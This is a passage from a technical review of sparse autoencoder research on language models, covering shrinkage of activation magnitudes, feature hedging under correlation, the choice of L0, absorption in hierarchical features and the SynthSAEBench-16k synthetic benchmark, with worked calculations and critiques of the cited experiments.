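where c is the strength of the penalty and d is the number of dimensions. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so it can erase a weak one while barely changing a strong one. The decoder might then learn mostly from strong firings, in which the feature's direction is clearest. This is only a guess, and the other designs also discard weak activations, so it would need a direct test.

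### Shrinking without a penalty

An SAE can get magnitudes wrong even when it has no L1 penalty and has learned exactly the right directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed an SAE with no biases whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They assumed that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in small toy models of superposition.

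Suppose three features fire with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, where they partly cancel. The resulting activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the true feature directions gives latent activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature appears to be the strongest when it is actually the weakest, and the third appears to be inactive.

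No encoder could reliably undo this, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 along the second dimension would produce the same activation as strengths of 1.0 and 0.8.

Cui and colleagues' second example has three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each latent computes its own feature's strength minus the average of the other two, which gives 0.3, 0 and 0 after the ReLU. Part of this error comes from the encoder, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation exactly. A better encoder could therefore keep the second feature, but it still couldn't recover the original strengths.

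Cui and colleagues also claim that, under these assumptions, the true directions minimise the SAE's reconstruction loss whenever the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. That can't be right in general for the triangle, because four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, while the three true directions leave an error in the example above. The examples therefore show what can happen after an SAE finds the true directions, but not that training would find them.

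Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact in the limit where features are so sparse that at most one fires at a time, so the problem disappears there. They also trained SAEs on synthetic data with magnitudes drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and found that each latent responded to fewer features as sparsity increased. This agrees with the theory, but they measured how many features each latent mixes, not how much it shrinks them.

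Whether interference systematically shrinks readings also depends on how the feature directions are arranged. In the polygons, active features can only lower each other's readings, but with random directions, as in SynthSAEBench, interference raises some readings and lowers others.

### Magnitudes in real models

The available evidence about real magnitudes comes from SAE latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that the distribution of a latent's activations often has several peaks, especially in early layers. None of the magnitude rules above produces a distribution with more than one peak. The peaks might mean that a true feature fires at several characteristic strengths, but a latent that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to another would also produce two peaks.

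The same work counted latent firings over about 15 million tokens and estimated each latent's importance as its average squared activation, including the zeros, which equals p × E[m²]. The logarithm of firing rate roughly followed a Gaussian distribution, while the logarithm of importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If all latents had the same mean squared magnitude when active, the two distributions would have the same shape. The difference is evidence against giving every feature the same magnitude distribution, at least if latents resemble features in this respect.

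The penalty used in training can distort these measurements. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured the distortion as γ, the single number by which to divide an SAE's reconstructions so that they best match the original activations. On activations from a small language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as the penalty increased. It was close to 1 for gated SAEs, which use separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly.

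The size of the bias also varies between models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) found values of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess-playing model and 0.80 for SAEs trained on an Othello-playing one. At 0.80, the reconstructions would have to be 25% larger to remove the bias. A single scaling factor can't restore individual magnitudes, though, because the L1 penalty removes a larger share of a weak activation than of a strong one.

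Researchers can instead keep the same latents active and refit their strengths. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) did this, the activations of an L1 SAE rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. The average activation of a TopK SAE didn't change.

TopK activations avoid that bias, but they may still differ from the true magnitudes. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its feature, the activation that best reconstructs that feature on its own is 0.8 times the true magnitude. Interference also makes the activations vary, even for a feature that always fires at the same strength.

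Weak activations are the hardest part of the distribution to measure, because TopK and L1 SAEs both drop them and refitting can't recover them. If a latent rarely fires weakly, the feature it represents might itself rarely be weakly active, or the SAE might have removed its weak activations.

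## Correlated features: the feature hedging and wrong-sparsity experiments

In the plain generator, each feature activates independently of the others. In real text, a passage about cooking is more likely to mention ingredients and less likely to mention tax law, so the features for these topics are presumably correlated too. This kind of correlation causes a fault in SAEs that can be completely hidden in tests with independent features.

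Take two perpendicular unit directions, A and B, each with magnitude 1 when active. The SAE has one latent, which outputs 1 when A is on and 0 when it is off, plus a constant decoder bias. B fires with probability q₁ when A is on and q₀ when A is off. Since the latent carries no other information about B, the lowest squared error comes from outputting the average activation in each case, which is q₀B when A is off and A + q₁B when A is on. The bias supplies the first average, and the latent's direction has to supply the difference between the two:

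w = A + (q₁ − q₀)B

If the features are independent, q₁ equals q₀ and the latent points exactly along A, while B's average contribution goes into the bias. If A makes B more likely, the latent contains some of B, and if A makes B less likely, it contains a negative amount of B. If q₁ − q₀ is 0.5, the latent's cosine with A is 1/√1.25, or 0.89. A generator that samples features independently sets this difference to zero, so it can't reveal the fault no matter how many features the SAE misses.

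A cosine of 0.89 would still count as a recovered feature under the 0.8 cutoff in the 3,200-feature test. But the latent picks up a share of every correlated feature that the SAE doesn't track. A hundred such features, each 10 percentage points more likely when A is on, would lower the cosine to 0.71. A thousand features, each 1 point more likely, would lower it only to 0.95, although in both cases an average of ten more features are active when A is on. The harm comes mostly from untracked features that are common when A is on. A wide SAE tends to miss only rare features, so the effect should be smaller.

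### Hedging in small generators

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the fault in *Feature Hedging* and tested it in almost the same setting. They planted two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with one latent and an L1 penalty. Unlike in the calculation, the SAE also had to learn when its latent should fire.

| Relation | Second feature's rate when the first is on | Rate when the first is off | What the latent learned |
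|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | The first feature only |
| Hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | The first plus some of the second |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same, unless the penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | The first minus some of the second |

In the independent case, the decoder bias contained the second feature with a size of 0.2, matching the calculation. In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. The calculation gives a fifth, but a trained latent can also output a larger value when both features are on, which raises the best ratio to 0.24.

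A high penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. Mixing some of the second feature into the latent then makes it fire weakly when that feature is on alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. There are no extra firings to discourage in a hierarchy, because the second feature is never on alone, or under negative correlation, because the mixture makes the latent fire less.

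When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both correlated features perfectly, even with a low penalty. Hedging therefore requires both a shortage of latents and correlated features, and the 3,200-feature test had neither.

An earlier experiment shows the same contrast with more features. In *Broken Latents*, chanind and Till (2024) trained SAEs with five latents on data made from 20 perpendicular features. From the first feature to the last, firing rates rose to 0.3 and magnitudes fell from 20 to 1. When the features were independent, the SAEs cleanly recovered the five with the largest p × m² (firing rate times squared magnitude), which were in the lower middle of the frequency range. They did not learn eleven features that fired more often. At least in this small case, variance rather than frequency determined which features the SAEs learned, which the 3,200-feature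 test had left unresolved.

The experimenters then made one of the unlearned features fire whenever either of two learned features did. The latents for the two learned features each absorbed part of the unlearned one, and each also took on a negative amount of the other learned feature. The post suggests that these negative amounts compensate when both latents fire, because the reconstruction would otherwise contain too much of the feature they share.

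### Hedging in language models

On language models, Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly. If an SAE's latents contain parts of a missing feature, then giving that feature its own latent should remove those parts from the old latents. They trained an SAE, copied it, added 64 latents to one of the two, and continued training both on the same text. For each old latent, they took the difference between its directions in the two SAEs and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new latents' directions, then subtracted how much lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions. The average over all old latents is the "hedging degree".

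On Gemma-2-2B, hedging degree was highest in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but did not reach zero, even with 65,536 latents.

This agrees with the toy results, but hedging degree is an imperfect measure because random directions are a lenient control. Any two training runs drift apart somewhat, probably most in the directions where real activations vary most. The new latents also lie in those directions, so they would overlap with the drift somewhat more than random directions do, even without hedging.

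The measure also captures only the effect of adding 64 latents. That enlarges an SAE with 128 latents by half, but it enlarges one with 65,536 by only a thousandth and can affect few of the old latents. A wide SAE could be hedging over thousands of missing features and still have a low score. When Chanin and colleagues varied the number of added latents at a width of 8,192, the score rose until they had added about 250.

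They also looked at a single added latent, which responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking to stylesheets. The pairing makes sense, though one example can't show how common such cases are.

### A partial remedy

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general feature's latent stops firing when a more specific latent takes over its direction. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but each of their inner dictionaries acts as a narrow SAE and so hedges more.

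Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out. Hedging adds specific features to the encoder of a general latent, while absorption subtracts them, so the right weight on the inner losses might balance the two. In a generator with one general feature and three specific ones that each accompanied it 15% of the time, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. The researchers started training from the correct solution, so the result shows that this solution was roughly stable but is little evidence of whether training would find it. When the specific features accompanied the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three.

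On Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inwards produced SAEs that beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, including one that tests how well a few latents classify text. SAEs with heavier inner weights scored higher on Spurious Correlation Removal, but this benchmark can give better SAEs lower scores.

### When too few latents can fire

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still fire too few of them on a sample if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this problem with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of samples, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

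A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, where it had started. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature and none of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of the first feature, and when it was zero, they picked up none of it. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features at all.

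An example from the same work shows the incentive to mix features. Suppose A is on alone 40% of the time, A and B are on together 40% of the time, and only one latent can fire at a time. With the true directions, the SAE misses B whenever both are on, and the average error is 0.4. Replacing A's latent with a 60/40 mixture of A and B reduces the error to 0.15. But the example holds the second latent fixed at B. If both latents could change, the SAE could use one for A alone and the other for A and B together, and the error would fall to zero.

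Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for TopK SAEs without biases. If two features are active and only one of their latents fires, tilting that latent slightly towards the other feature lowers the error in proportion to the product of the two features' magnitudes. The argument requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so it implies mixing even for independent features, but none appeared in the experiment.

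The decoder bias probably explains the difference. The proof leaves out this bias, but in the experiment it could supply the average of whatever the SAE dropped. BatchTopK also uses nearly the same cutoff for every sample, so one latent's firing hardly affects another's. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents on each sample, so one latent can displace another, which might cause slight mixing even between independent features.

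The proof also does not account for the negative mixtures, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it does. Magnitudes are positive, so their product always favours a positive mixture. The two-feature calculation, which includes a bias, gives the right sign in all three cases.

### Fifty features, and an L0 that is too high

The larger generator had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with firing rates falling from 0.345 to 0.05 and a random pattern of correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the average number of active features as 11. (The stated rates add up to about 9.9, so the actual rates were presumably a little higher.)

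At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

The SAE with an L0 of 5, whose latents mixed features, had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would pick the wrong one. The comparison is slightly unfair because the constructed SAE had its bias set to zero. If the features had magnitudes near 1, fitting the bias would remove roughly a third of the difference, but the SAE with mixed latents would still have a much lower error.

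The problem at high L0 is different. Suppose an SAE replaces the latents A and B with A − cB and B, for some positive c. It can still rebuild every sample exactly, because the second latent can add back what the first removes, but both latents have to fire when A is on alone. The correct L0 doesn't allow this extra firing. A higher L0 does, and the true and altered pairs then give the same reconstruction error.

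This may be why training can correct an L0 that is too high more easily than one that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. For an SAE with 25 latents trained on the same 50 features, the best L0 was close to 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent. Setting L0 to the true number of active features would therefore be wrong for an SAE with fewer latents than features, which probably describes all SAEs for language models.

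### Finding the right L0 in a real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 without known features by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents. If many latents contain part of the same feature, they point in more similar directions and the average rises. In the generator with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also where a classifier using a few latents performed best. The average cosine had a clear minimum for Llama, but for one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range of L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

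This is fairly good evidence that an L0 well below 100 is too low for these models, but weaker evidence that mixing is the cause, because a latent that misses many of its feature's weaker firings would also be a poor classifier, even if its direction were perfect.

The cosine measure also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allow for small random overlaps, but a network may learn to place correlated features close together, in which case a correct dictionary would have a high average cosine too. An SAE that wrongly separated these features would then score better than one that recovered them correctly.

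In the earlier work, however, L0 had only a minor effect on hedging degree compared with width. The two findings are compatible because hedging degree detects only the mixing that disappears when the SAE gains new latents. If the SAE still can't fire enough latents at once, adding more doesn't remove the cause of the mixing.

### An older puzzle: composed features

Researchers had worried about latents that represent combinations of features before they had a theory of hedging. Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024) that the L1 penalty favours such latents, because it is smaller when one latent fires than when two do.

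A follow-up experiment the same year used four features, representing two colours and two shapes, and every sample had one colour and one shape. A tiny network compressed the features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle".

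In the first dataset, a sample's colour and shape always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. A commenter objected that this made the combinations the natural features of the data, and the experimenter agreed. In the second dataset, colour and shape had independent strengths, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently.

The L1 penalty can also explain this result. With strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, describing a sample by its colour and shape gives an average penalty of 1.00, and describing it by the diagonals gives 0.94. Both descriptions reconstruct the sample perfectly, so the diagonals, which the SAEs learned, give the lower training loss.

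In a third version, three quarters of the samples contained only a colour or only a shape, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. Some SAEs still learned combinations, which is harder to explain because the true features had the lower penalty. One commenter suspected that SAEs this small get stuck in poor solutions, and another pointed out that Conjecture's much larger generator had not caused this problem.

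Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom later cited the experiment as evidence that SAEs can't separate composed features. That seems too strong, because in the first two datasets the objective favoured the combinations, and in the third the SAEs sometimes failed to minimise their objective.

### How strongly do real features fire together?

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also produced some of the few measurements of co-firing in language models. They recorded which SAE latents fired on each token in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, then compared how often each pair fired together to the product of their separate rates, which is the rate expected if they fired independently. The observed rates were more spread out than independence would predict. Many pairs fired together less often than expected. Some fired together more often, but that group shrank as the SAEs got wider.

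They then linked latents that tended to fire on the same tokens and removed the weaker links. Most latents ended up with no links, and the rest formed small clusters. In one Gemma cluster, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" fired together on phrases such as "many of".

The method Clarke and colleagues used doesn't establish their conclusion that most latents are independent. They raised the cutoff for links until no cluster had more than 200 latents, so a latent without links may still have many weak correlations. In the two-feature calculation, weak correlations with many missing features can do as much damage as a strong correlation with one.

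SAE training may also hide correlation between features. If two features often fire together, an SAE can use one active latent instead of two by giving the combination its own latent, or by switching one latent off when the other fires. The latents would then look more independent than the underlying features. The correlations most relevant to hedging are also the hardest to measure, because they involve features for which the SAE has no latent. A wider SAE might have latents for some of them, but it would be subject to the same distortions.

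Measuring feature correlations without SAEs has to start from the text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* does this by using words as features. Each sample records which words occur in a piece of internet text, and a small network compresses that record into fewer dimensions. The correlations are real because they come directly from the text, but they are between words in the same passage. An SAE's training data instead depend on which features are active together on a single token, and many features don't correspond to words.

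## Hierarchical features: parent and child features in small generators

A generator can impose a stricter relation than correlation by making a child feature fire only on samples where its parent fires, while the parent can also fire without the child. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word is 'short'", because "short" always starts with S but many other words do too.

Hierarchy causes hedging when an SAE has too few latents. It also causes absorption, which can occur even when the SAE has a latent for every feature and the correct L0.

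### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let the parent P and the child C be perpendicular unit directions, each with magnitude 1 when active. Each sample contains neither feature, P alone, or P + C. An SAE with the true directions reconstructs every sample perfectly. On P + C, it fires two latents, each with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

If the child's latent instead points along the unit vector (P + C)/√2, it can reproduce P + C by itself at strength √2, so the sparsity penalty falls to 1.41. The parent's latent must still fire on P alone but stay off when C is present. A one-layer encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with P − C, which gives 1 for P alone and 0 for P + C. Reconstruction is still perfect, and only one latent fires on P + C instead of two.

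Training can reach this solution gradually. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ on joint samples, and the total cost is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault and proved a version of this result in *A is for Absorption*. They let the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, so their penalty falls from 2 to 1, but the conclusion is the same. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its k latents for something else.

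Absorption adds no reconstruction error here because C fires only when P does. If C sometimes fired alone, its latent would wrongly add P to the reconstruction. A similar error occurs when two children of the same parent (siblings) fire together, because both of their latents add the parent's direction.

### Four features, with and without a hierarchy

Chanin and colleagues planted four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions. One fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. An SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently.

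The experimenters then made one of the rarer features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, while keeping the child's overall rate at 5%. The SAE absorbed the parent, as the calculation predicts, and still recovered the other two features perfectly. Since the child's frequency didn't change, its dependence on the parent must have caused the absorption.

Recovery scores are misleading for this SAE. The parent's latent has a perfect cosine of 1 with the parent but misses a fifth of the parent's firings. The child's latent fires on exactly the right samples, but its cosine with the child is only 0.71.

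Chanin and colleagues also let the parent feature's magnitude vary. The parent's latent then still fired weakly on many samples that contained both parent and child. For example, it fired at 0.22 when both features had magnitude 1, and it turned off completely when the parent's magnitude fell to 0.75. The child's latent supplies a fixed amount of the parent feature, and the parent's latent corrects that amount by firing weakly. The researchers call this partial absorption.

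In the other variant, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 on joint samples, so even a few samples with the child alone made absorption much milder. With the L1 coefficient given for the main experiment, there should have been almost no absorption, because it would increase the reconstruction error on child-only samples by at least ten times as much as it would reduce the L1 penalty. Either this variant used a larger penalty, or training stopped short of the best solution.

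### Trees with twenty features

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested their remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, on a larger hierarchy. They arranged 20 features in a tree, in a 20-dimensional space. A child could fire only when its parent did, and never at the same time as a sibling. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed the parents, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept the parents' latents on when their children fired and recovered the planted directions with small errors.

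The nested losses explain the difference. When an inner dictionary includes the parent's latent but not the child's, its squared error on P + C is 2 if the parent latent stays off and 1 if it fires. Absorption reduces the L1 penalty by at most 0.59 times the L1 coefficient, so with any ordinary coefficient it no longer lowers that dictionary's loss.

The experimenters also helped the Matryoshka SAE by adjusting its penalty towards the true average number of active features, 1.23, which would be unknown for a real model. They don't report results for a version of the generator without the hierarchy.

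In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) adapted this generator to test a Matching Pursuit SAE. Their tree has 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. Magnitudes follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25. Parents and children are always perpendicular, but the researchers varied the cosine between siblings from 0 to 0.9.

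When sibling features were perpendicular, the L1 and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parent features, even though they were trained to the correct L0. The Matryoshka SAE failed in two of the four runs shown. In the other two it avoided absorption, but its latents for siblings pointed partly away from one another. Matching Pursuit recovered every direction and coefficient exactly, both with perpendicular siblings and with siblings whose cosine similarity was 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 every design did badly.

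Matching Pursuit has an advantage on this data. For a sample with 1.7 of the parent P and 1.3 of the child C, an encoder with the true directions subtracts 1.7P, then 1.3C, and leaves no residual. A latent along P + C would fire first if it existed, but it would leave a residual of 0.2P − 0.2C, so the reconstruction loss favours the true directions. This happens because the magnitudes vary. If both features always fired at strength 1, the combined latent would reconstruct the sample in one step, and the loss would not favour either solution.

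Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the method's assumptions match this kind of structure and may suit flat or entangled features poorly. They don't report a test on features without hierarchy, so their experiment can't show whether the method would still outperform the others on them.

The tree is also unusually simple. Exactly one top-level feature fires on each sample, with at most one of its children. That allows only 20 combinations: eight childless features, three parents alone, and nine parent-child pairs. An SAE with 20 latents can give each combination its own latent, which here amounts to full absorption. In a language model, many unrelated features presumably fire together, so there would be far too many combinations to give each its own latent. But absorption doesn't require such a small set, since it also occurred in the four-feature experiment, where two of the features were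 independent.

### Did the remedies carry over?

Each remedy was tested on the kind of tree that suits it, but only the Matryoshka SAE's success has clearly carried over to language models. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption of features for a word's first letter on Gemma-2-2B. With an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for their SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Their SAE needed one latent per letter on average, against three for BatchTopK, but its reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%.

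*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small. Matryoshka SAEs again did much better than TopK on absorption, but Matching Pursuit did significantly worse than TopK, despite having the best reconstruction. Matching Pursuit also fails on SynthSAEBench, which has a forest of 128 trees.

The 20-feature tree of Costa and colleagues therefore ranks the methods in the wrong order, at least for this measure of absorption, with Matching Pursuit first and Matryoshka looking unreliable. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the L0 of the Matching Pursuit SAE on GPT-2 could vary up to a limit. Still, exact recovery on this tree poorly predicted how the method would perform on a language model.

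### A generator in which almost nothing is recovered

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested nested features in a much more crowded space. The generator has 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. Each feature fires on one sample in 32, with a magnitude between 1 and 2. In a chosen share of the pairs, the child's firings are kept only when the parent fires too.

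The experiment comes from a question in a published list of open problems: when does an SAE recover the planted features, and when does it merge them? An SAE recovers the features if each one has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. It merges two features if a latent lies very close to a combination of them. In theory, an SAE should merge a single nested pair, because the best dictionary for exact sparse coding has one latent along the parent and one along P + C, as in the absorbed pair above.

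Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs, the L1 penalty and the number of latents. None of the 200 SAEs trained by the specified procedure recovered all the features, and none merged any. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster optimiser on every combination of settings, gave the same result, although a third of them had too few latents to recover all the features.

Nearly every latent was a mixture of many features, which Plascencia calls the diffuse phase. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but at most 4.6% of features had a matching latent in any setting. In the main runs, the median feature's best cosine similarity with any latent was between 0.47 and 0.73. Random latents would reach about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the features' directions. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

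| Generator | Features and dimensions | Average active features | L1 SAE without hierarchy | L1 SAE with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 4 in 50 | 0.4 | Recovers all features | Absorbs the parent |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 20 in 20 | 1.2 | Not reported | Absorbs parents |
| Costa and colleagues | 20 in 20 | 1.4 | Not reported | Absorbs parents |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | 4 to 8 | Recovers almost none | Recovers almost none |

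This result limits but doesn't contradict the earlier finding that flat SAEs learn aligned features in favourable conditions. The smaller generators have no more features than dimensions, and very few features are active at once. The failure Plascencia reports also occurs without nested pairs, so hierarchy can't be its cause. It resembles the failure in the 3,200-feature test, where three of the four SAE designs recovered almost nothing even though all the features were independent.

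The penalties may have been too weak. The SAEs in the main runs fired about 75 to 123 latents per sample, when only 4 to 8 features were active. A dictionary with latents pointing both ways along 64 perpendicular axes could reconstruct every sample perfectly without containing any of the true features. By a rough estimate, its latent activations would add up to 28 per sample, against 12 for the true coefficients. At the largest penalty coefficient, 0.01, using the true features would therefore lower the penalty term by about 0.16. But with a one-layer encoder, interference between the true directions would add at least 0.7 to the reconstruction loss. If this estimate is right, the objective favours a diffuse solution, and better training would not help.

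The experiment also can't isolate the effect of hierarchy, as Plascencia acknowledges. Nesting a child makes it 32 times rarer, because it can fire only when two independent events coincide. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the child's firing rate fixed. A better version of the larger test would do the same and start from settings where an SAE recovers the features when none are nested.

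### Do language models have strict hierarchies?

The best evidence for absorption in language models comes from a spelling task. Chanin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a token's first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for SAE latents that also detected it. One latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", although the classifier identified that token's first letter correctly. A different latent, which responds to "short", fired instead.

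To test whether this latent carried the missing information, the researchers set its activation to zero. This sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, which is good evidence that the latent had absorbed that direction.

The "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly. A generator could reproduce this by making the child five times as strong as its parent. The absorbing latent would then have a cosine of 0.98 with the child, so a recovery score would not detect the fault. Absorption would also reduce the L1 penalty by 0.90 on each joint sample instead of 0.59, which strengthens the incentive to absorb. These numbers come from a single token, but they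 suggest that toy models with equal magnitudes make absorption look easier to detect than it is.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. It therefore misses partial absorption, which their toy model produced when magnitudes varied or the child feature sometimes fired alone. A low absorption rate, like the Matryoshka SAE's 0.05, doesn't rule out partial absorption.

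Spelling is also a special case, because it necessarily follows the strict rule and has the exclusive siblings of the toy trees. The word "short" always starts with S, and a token can't be both "short" and "snake". Topic features need not behave this way, because a sentence can be about algebra and geometry at once. The spelling results therefore show that language models contain some hierarchies like the planted ones, but not that most hierarchies are like them.

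Researchers could look for other hierarchies by finding pairs of latents in which one fires only when the other does. Cao and colleagues found that this test picks up many unrelated pairs. One latent in their SAE had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so it counted as a parent of most of the more selective latents. A latent for words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it also fired weakly on those two words. A generator that copied its hierarchy from this test would have too many parent-child pairs.

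Cao and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to detect when the child's latent fires, and also required the directions of both latents to align with the classifier's. This removed the political latent from the "time" family. They also built the strict rule into the architecture of an SAE, so that a child latent can fire only when its assigned parent does.

This Tree SAE explained more variance than TopK and had about as little absorption as Matryoshka. The reconstruction result is weak evidence that strict gating isn't badly wrong for GPT-2. A badly wrong rule should have hurt reconstruction, but the Tree SAE can exempt latents from the rule by attaching them to an imaginary root that is always active.

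Siblings in the Tree SAE fired together less than 3% of the time. This seems to support treating siblings as exclusive, but the low rate may come more from the architecture's limit on active latents than from the model's features. In the sparsest two-layer version, about 26 parent latents and 6 child latents can fire on each token, so most active parents have no active child, let alone two.

Cao and colleagues also report that the rigid structure leaves many latents that never fire, and they suggest a softer rule. The equivalent in a generator would be to let children sometimes fire without their parents. In the four-feature experiment, even a 5% rate of such firings weakened absorption considerably.

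## SynthSAEBench-16k: a large generator that combines several properties

Most of the generators described so far vary one or two properties, and many have fewer than 50 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to combine unequal firing rates, correlation, hierarchy and superposition in one large generator. They also published a fixed version, SynthSAEBench-16k, so that researchers could compare SAE designs on the same planted features. Its 16,384 features are a compromise between size and speed. One GPU can produce 100 million samples in about five minutes at this size, but would take four hours with a million features.

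### How the generator makes a sample

1. It draws one Gaussian number for each feature. The numbers are slightly correlated, because each is a weighted sum of 25 shared random factors plus a part of its own.
2. It compares each number with a threshold, which depends on how often the feature should fire. A feature with a rate of 0.4 fires when its number exceeds 0.25, and one with a rate of 0.0005 fires when it exceeds 3.29.
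3. It draws a magnitude for each firing feature from that feature's rectified Gaussian.
4. It applies the hierarchy. Children whose parent is off go silent, and if several siblings are still on, only one of them, picked at random, stays on. Each remaining child's magnitude is then scaled by how strongly its parent fires.
5. It multiplies each feature's direction by its magnitude, adds up the results, and adds a constant offset of length 0.5. There is no noise term.

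The experimenter can set firing rates and correlations separately by thresholding correlated Gaussians (a Gaussian copula). The hierarchy rules would otherwise make child features fire less often than intended, so the generator raises their chance of firing in step 2.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Average number of active features | 34 |
| Stated firing rates | 0.4 to 0.0005, Zipf's law with exponent 0.5 |
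| Trees | 128, with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Features in trees | 10,880 |
| Features outside trees | 5,504 |
| Correlation | 25 shared factors, scale 0.1 |

### What the settings imply

The rarest features in SynthSAEBench-16k are much more common than the rarest in the 3,200-feature test. The lowest stated firing rate is 0.0005, so a feature with that rate fires about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend. About half of the features in the 3,200-feature test have lower rates, and the rarest would fire about 630 times in as many samples.

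The random correlations are weak too, typically about 0.05 in either direction between two of the Gaussian numbers. If two features each fire on 0.2% of samples, a correlation of +0.05 raises each one's rate to about 0.32% when the other is on. By the two-feature calculation for hedging, a latent for one would pick up very little of the other. Even if it picked up that much of all 12,288 features outside the 4,096 most frequent, its cosine with its own feature would still be about 0.99.

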